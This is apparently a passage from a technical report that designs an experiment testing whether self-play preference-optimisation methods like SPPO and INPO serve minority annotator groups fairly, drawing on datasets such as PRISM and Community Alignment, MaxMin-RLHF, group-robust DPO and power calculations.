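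The coffee experiment simulated one comparison per person from that person's ratings and used separate ratings to measure the outcome. A parallel test with six answers to one question used ratings made up by a language model. The method also requires information about each user's groups, both in training and when it answers. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if this information is unrelated to what people prefer, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than the one Nash methods already give the population as a whole.

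## Design a test of fairness between annotators

To find out how self-play treats people who disagree, researchers would have to train on preferences from known groups and then measure the win rate in each group. They would mainly compare a self-play method, either SPPO or INPO, with iterative DPO, using the same starting model, prompts and oracle. In recent work, Chen and colleagues count it as a benefit of S-SPPO that it needs no human preference labels, but without such labels nobody can tell who disagreed.

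### Choose data that identify the annotators

Many preference datasets cannot support this test. HH, Anthropic's collection of 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, doesn't show who made which comparison. PRISM and Community Alignment do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment and compared it with PRISM:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
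|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | US and UK (473 people) | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (2,215 people) |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so it can show that two groups have different tastes overall, but not that they disagreed about the same answers. Community Alignment can show such disagreement for its 2,582 shared prompts, but ten verdicts are still few for any one prompt. If seven out of ten people choose the same one of two answers, the 95% interval for the share of the population that prefers it runs from 35% to 93%, so analysts have to pool many prompts.

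Zhang, Milli and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset with several annotators per prompt, although MultiPref already had four per pair. MultiPref is useful for checking whether a preference model can identify disputed pairs, but its roughly 10,000 pairs are few for training a separate model for each group. DICES also has several annotators per conversation, but it covers safety rather than general preferences. The newer *PLURAL* (2026) has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has 53,988 for India and 32,648 for Brazil, even counting only the prompts that its annotators wrote themselves.

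Community Alignment is therefore the best starting point, though its annotators came from a data-labelling platform and may not resemble their countries' populations. Its labels cover only the answers that annotators saw. They are enough to train and check a preference model, but measuring the final win rates requires new labels for the trained models' answers.

### Make sure the answers differ

A method can't learn to give a minority the answer it wants if that answer never appears in training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. They placed people and models on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security ("survival") to self-expression. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's positions.

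Sampling more answers did little to help. In sets of four answers sampled independently at temperature 1, only 15% contained an answer with traditional values and 30% one with survival values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, those shares rose to 60% and 53%. Fine-tuned models, including DPO models, won close to half their comparisons with the original model when trained on the independently sampled answers, and around 70–90% when trained on the varied sets. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and judged these comparisons, in both cases by picking the answer closer to a given value.

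SPPO and INPO sample independently from the current model, so they could face the same shortage. Asking for varied answers in a single request would break the independence between answers that INPO's proof requires. It would be better to fine-tune the starting model on varied answers, so that ordinary sampling produces some variety, and to give every method that same starting model. Before any preference training, the researchers should check how often the groups prefer different answers among the samples. If the groups rarely disagree, the experiment can't distinguish a fair method from an unfair one.

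### Define the groups before training

Demographic groups are easy to explain, and people can check whether they belong to one, but these groups can hide most of the disagreement among their members. In every country that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values, so a country's average would describe many of its residents poorly.

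The alternative is to find clusters in the labels. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best explains their choices, refits each model to its annotators and repeats. In the paper's experiments, this procedure had sorted every user correctly by the fourth repetition. But GPT-4 had simulated those users from two contrasting sets of instructions, and real people are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

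Annotators are easier to assign to the right cluster when they have made more comparisons. Suppose two clusters disagree on 30% of comparisons, and each annotator sides with their own cluster in 70% of those. A PRISM annotator with the median 19 comparisons would have about six disputed ones, enough to identify the right cluster 84% of the time. A Community Alignment annotator with 67 comparisons would have about 20 disputed ones, enough to identify it 97% of the time. Both figures assume the analyst already knows what each cluster prefers.

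The researchers have to choose how many clusters to look for, and a small group with unusual preferences may be absorbed into a larger one. Clusters also don't show whether demographic groups, such as older people or Hindi speakers, fare worse. The researchers should report results for both clusters and demographic groups, define both before training, and find the clusters in comparisons that they don't reuse for evaluation.

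### Build one oracle from separate groups

A single preference model trained on everyone's labels can learn the majority's preferences and predict the opposite of what the minority prefers. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of two simulated groups in the training data and tested a single reward model on each group separately.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
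|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the model was wrong about the minority more often than a coin toss would be. Its overall accuracy, weighted by group size, would still be 69%, close to the 68.6% it reached with equal groups, so a developer who checked only that average would miss the failure.

The experiment should therefore train one preference model per group and combine their probabilities into an oracle with stated weights, such as each group's share of the population. Comparing it with a second oracle, trained on all the labels together, would show how much unfairness comes from pooling. Even if each group's model follows Bradley-Terry, the weighted mixture can contain cycles, as in the tenants' example, so the experiment can test Nash methods where they should have an advantage.

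The labels must also preserve the disagreement. For each comparison, the researchers can choose a group at random according to the weights and sample a verdict from that group's model. If they instead record only the majority answer, the preference of a 40% minority is lost from the labels before training starts.

### Separate the game from the fairness objective

The experiment should compare offline DPO, iterative DPO, and either SPPO or INPO. It should also include a method that optimises for the worst-off group, because the others all optimise an average.

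MaxMin-RLHF fits a reward model rᵤ for each group u and looks for

max over π of min over u of E[ rᵤ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

At each step it finds the group with the lowest value and updates the policy on that group's reward. Which group is lowest depends on where each group's reward scale arbitrarily starts, because adding 10 to all of a group's scores makes the group look better off without changing its Bradley-Terry preferences. A group's win rate against the starting model would be a safer measure because it lies between 0 and 1 for every group.

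Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO. They minimise the largest DPO loss of any group:

min over π of max over g of DPO loss(π; data from group g)

Each group has a weight that grows exponentially with its accumulated loss, and groups with larger weights have more influence on the next update. This is the multiplicative-weights update again, applied to groups instead of answers. The method is also a game, but the opponent chooses which group counts most, whereas in SPPO it chooses a rival answer. Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-performing groups on global opinion data, and acknowledge that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance.

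Two details of this method could distort the comparison. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can give each group a different answer. That is much easier than finding one policy for everyone, so the other methods would need the same information. The loss also depends on how much a group's members agree. If they split 55 to 45 on every pair, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10. The method would keep giving the divided group extra weight even if that group's loss could fall no further.

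Four training runs would separate the two ideas:

| | Average over groups | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | Iterative DPO | Iterative DPO with group weights |
| SPPO loss | SPPO | SPPO with group weights |

Ramesh and colleagues show that their weights also work with IPO's squared loss, so extending them to SPPO looks feasible. Comparing the rows would show the effect of adding the game-derived loss, and comparing the columns would show the effect of adding the fairness objective.

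The researchers should use the same prompts, samples per prompt and number of rounds for all four, and try the same number of settings for each. MaxMin-RLHF may need more careful tuning than the others. *MPO* (2025) says it takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning updates, and warns that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable. Giving all four the same amount of compute could therefore leave MaxMin-RLHF with fewer attempts at tuning, so the researchers should report compute use alongside the results.

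### Let people from each group judge

The best judges are people from each group who did not label the training data. They should compare each method's answer with a reference answer, in random order and without knowing which is which. The same person should judge both methods on a prompt, which makes the difference between the methods easier to measure. The test also needs some direct comparisons between SPPO and iterative DPO, because a reference model that favours the majority can make an unfair policy look fair.

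A language model told to judge as a member of a group would be cheaper, but the evidence for such judges is indirect. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested a GPT-4o judge on model-generated answers they had selected and labelled for their survey. It identified the answer closer to a stated value with 80–91% accuracy, depending on the language and the value scale. On 120 labelled comparisons from PRISM, it was right 85.8% of the time for traditional against secular values and 78.3% for survival against self-expression. So a model can recognise a value described to it. Predicting what older Brazilians would choose is harder, since members of a group hold different values and also care about length, tone and accuracy.

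Even random mistakes by the judge would make differences harder to detect. If a judge gives the wrong verdict in 20% of comparisons, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 3, and detecting it takes 2.8 times as many comparisons. A judge that falls back on the majority's preferences when playing a minority member would do more harm, because it could hide unfairness completely. The researchers should therefore test each persona against verdicts from real members of the group, and compare its accuracy with how well one member's choices predict another's.

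### Work out the number of comparisons

Suppose the goal is to detect a 5-point difference between two methods within one group. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For independent samples with win rates near 50%, the number of comparisons per method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

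The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, and 0.25 is p(1 − p) at p = 0.5. Each group needs this many for each method. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, even if every judge came from the same group.

Pairing lowers the number. If the same people judge both methods on the same prompts and the two verdicts have a correlation ρ, the requirement becomes 1,570 · (1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 that is 785 prompts per group, and at ρ = 0.3 it is about 1,100. Several other things raise it again:

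- **Repeated judgments.** If each person judges 20 prompts and the differences they record have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, the requirement nearly doubles.
- **Several groups.** Testing four groups separately, with a stricter threshold to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, adds about 42%.
- **Differences between groups.** Showing that a method helps one group 5 points more than another takes twice as many comparisons in each group.

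Differences between training runs can matter more than any of these. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error below 1.8 points. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, one run per method is too few, no matter how many comparisons are collected. With five runs per method and ρ = 0.5, each group would need about 1,580 prompts spread over the runs. Two methods and four groups would then require about 12,600 judgments, and more if judgments are repeated or several tests are run.

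### The closest experiments so far

At least two studies have tested Nash methods on a divided population. Swamy and colleagues simulated three groups, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. In the film test, a Nash policy won 77.1% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, and a reward maximiser won 77.8%. Both scored zero on proportional representation, measured as the lowest ratio of a film's probability of selection to the share of people who ranked it first. This means each policy never recommended at least one film that somebody had ranked first. The paper's own proportional method scored 0.49 but won only 59.9% of comparisons.

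The Nash policy's one advantage over the reward maximiser was that it was harder to manipulate. When one group misreported its preferences to promote its favourite film, that film's probability rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points under the Nash policy and 6.1 under the reward maximiser. The paper's language-model experiment doesn't extend these comparisons, because DPO is its only baseline and GPT-4.1 labelled the groups' preferences.

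Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with self-play language models in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*. Their method, MNPO, trains a policy against several opponents instead of one. They claim better alignment under "heterogeneous annotator conditions", but the annotators are three reward models. They train one policy with each reward model, using the other two policies as opponents, and GPT-5-mini judges all the results. The table gives scores for models trained from Gemma-2-9B-it.

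| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 |
| MNPO, one reward model | 57.27 | 52.26 |
| MNPO with three reward models: ArmoRM's policy | 57.63 | 50.93 |
| MNPO with three reward models: Skywork's policy | 56.01 | 50.34 |
| MNPO with three reward models: Athene's policy | 59.64 | 51.17 |

On AlpacaEval, the best of the three policies leads DPO by 5.3 points, or about two standard errors on the rough measure, but SPPO and INPO lead DPO by less than one. A single judge's scores can't show whether the policies treat the three reward models fairly. Testing that would require each reward model to judge all three policies, which would give nine win rates. The result would still concern disagreements between reward models rather than between people.

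The theory behind MNPO doesn't guarantee more fairness either. Wu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the version with different reward models has no formal guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) point out that when all players share one oracle and each player's payoff is its average win rate, the ordinary two-player Nash policy already solves the game.

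Cai and Zheng's work also suggests showing annotators several answers from each method, which would reveal whether training had removed the ones that a minority wants. They consider a model that gives each user k answers to choose from, and prove that a suitable policy can win at least k/(k + 1) of comparisons with any single rival answer, which is two thirds for k = 2 and 80% for k = 4. Sampling k answers from a Nash policy can't guarantee much more than half, because the policy may keep repeating the majority's favourite. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, four samples from the Nash policy are all A, while four samples from a policy that picks A and B equally often include both answers 87.5% of the time.

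MaxMin-RLHF has the most relevant results for individual groups, though it doesn't include a Nash method. Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B on preferences from three pairs of simulated groups and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. With a single reward model and a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the minorities' win rates were 45.1%, 46.0% and 45.0%. With MaxMin-RLHF they were 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6%, and the majorities also did slightly better. With 50 prompts, an unpaired difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so none of the three gains is convincing by itself. It is more persuasive that all three minorities gained, although the same prompts were used for each.

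Munos and colleagues hoped that Nash policies would serve diverse people better, but none of these experiments trains SPPO, DNO or INPO on the preferences of several groups of real people and then measures each group's win rate. The table below lists possible results of such a test. Every method uses the same mixed oracle unless noted.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| SPPO beats iterative DPO by a similar margin in every group | The gain is real for all groups and does not come at a minority's expense |
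| SPPO has a higher average win rate but a lower one in the worst-off group | The gain comes from serving the majority better |
| SPPO has the same average but does better in the worst-off group | The game makes the policy fairer, as Munos and colleagues hoped; a larger effect on prompts with cyclic preferences would support this explanation |
| SPPO and iterative DPO do equally well in every group, and group weights help the worst-off group with both losses | Fairness depends on the objective, and the game adds nothing to it |
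| Every method treats the minority better with the mixed oracle than with the pooled one | Much of the unfairness came from the preference model, before the policy was trained |
| Persona-prompted judges find a difference between groups but people do not | The difference comes from the judges |
| No method differs from another, and the sampled answers were nearly alike | The training data gave the methods nothing to disagree about, so the test is uninformative |
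| The confidence intervals include both no difference and 5 points | The test was too small to decide |
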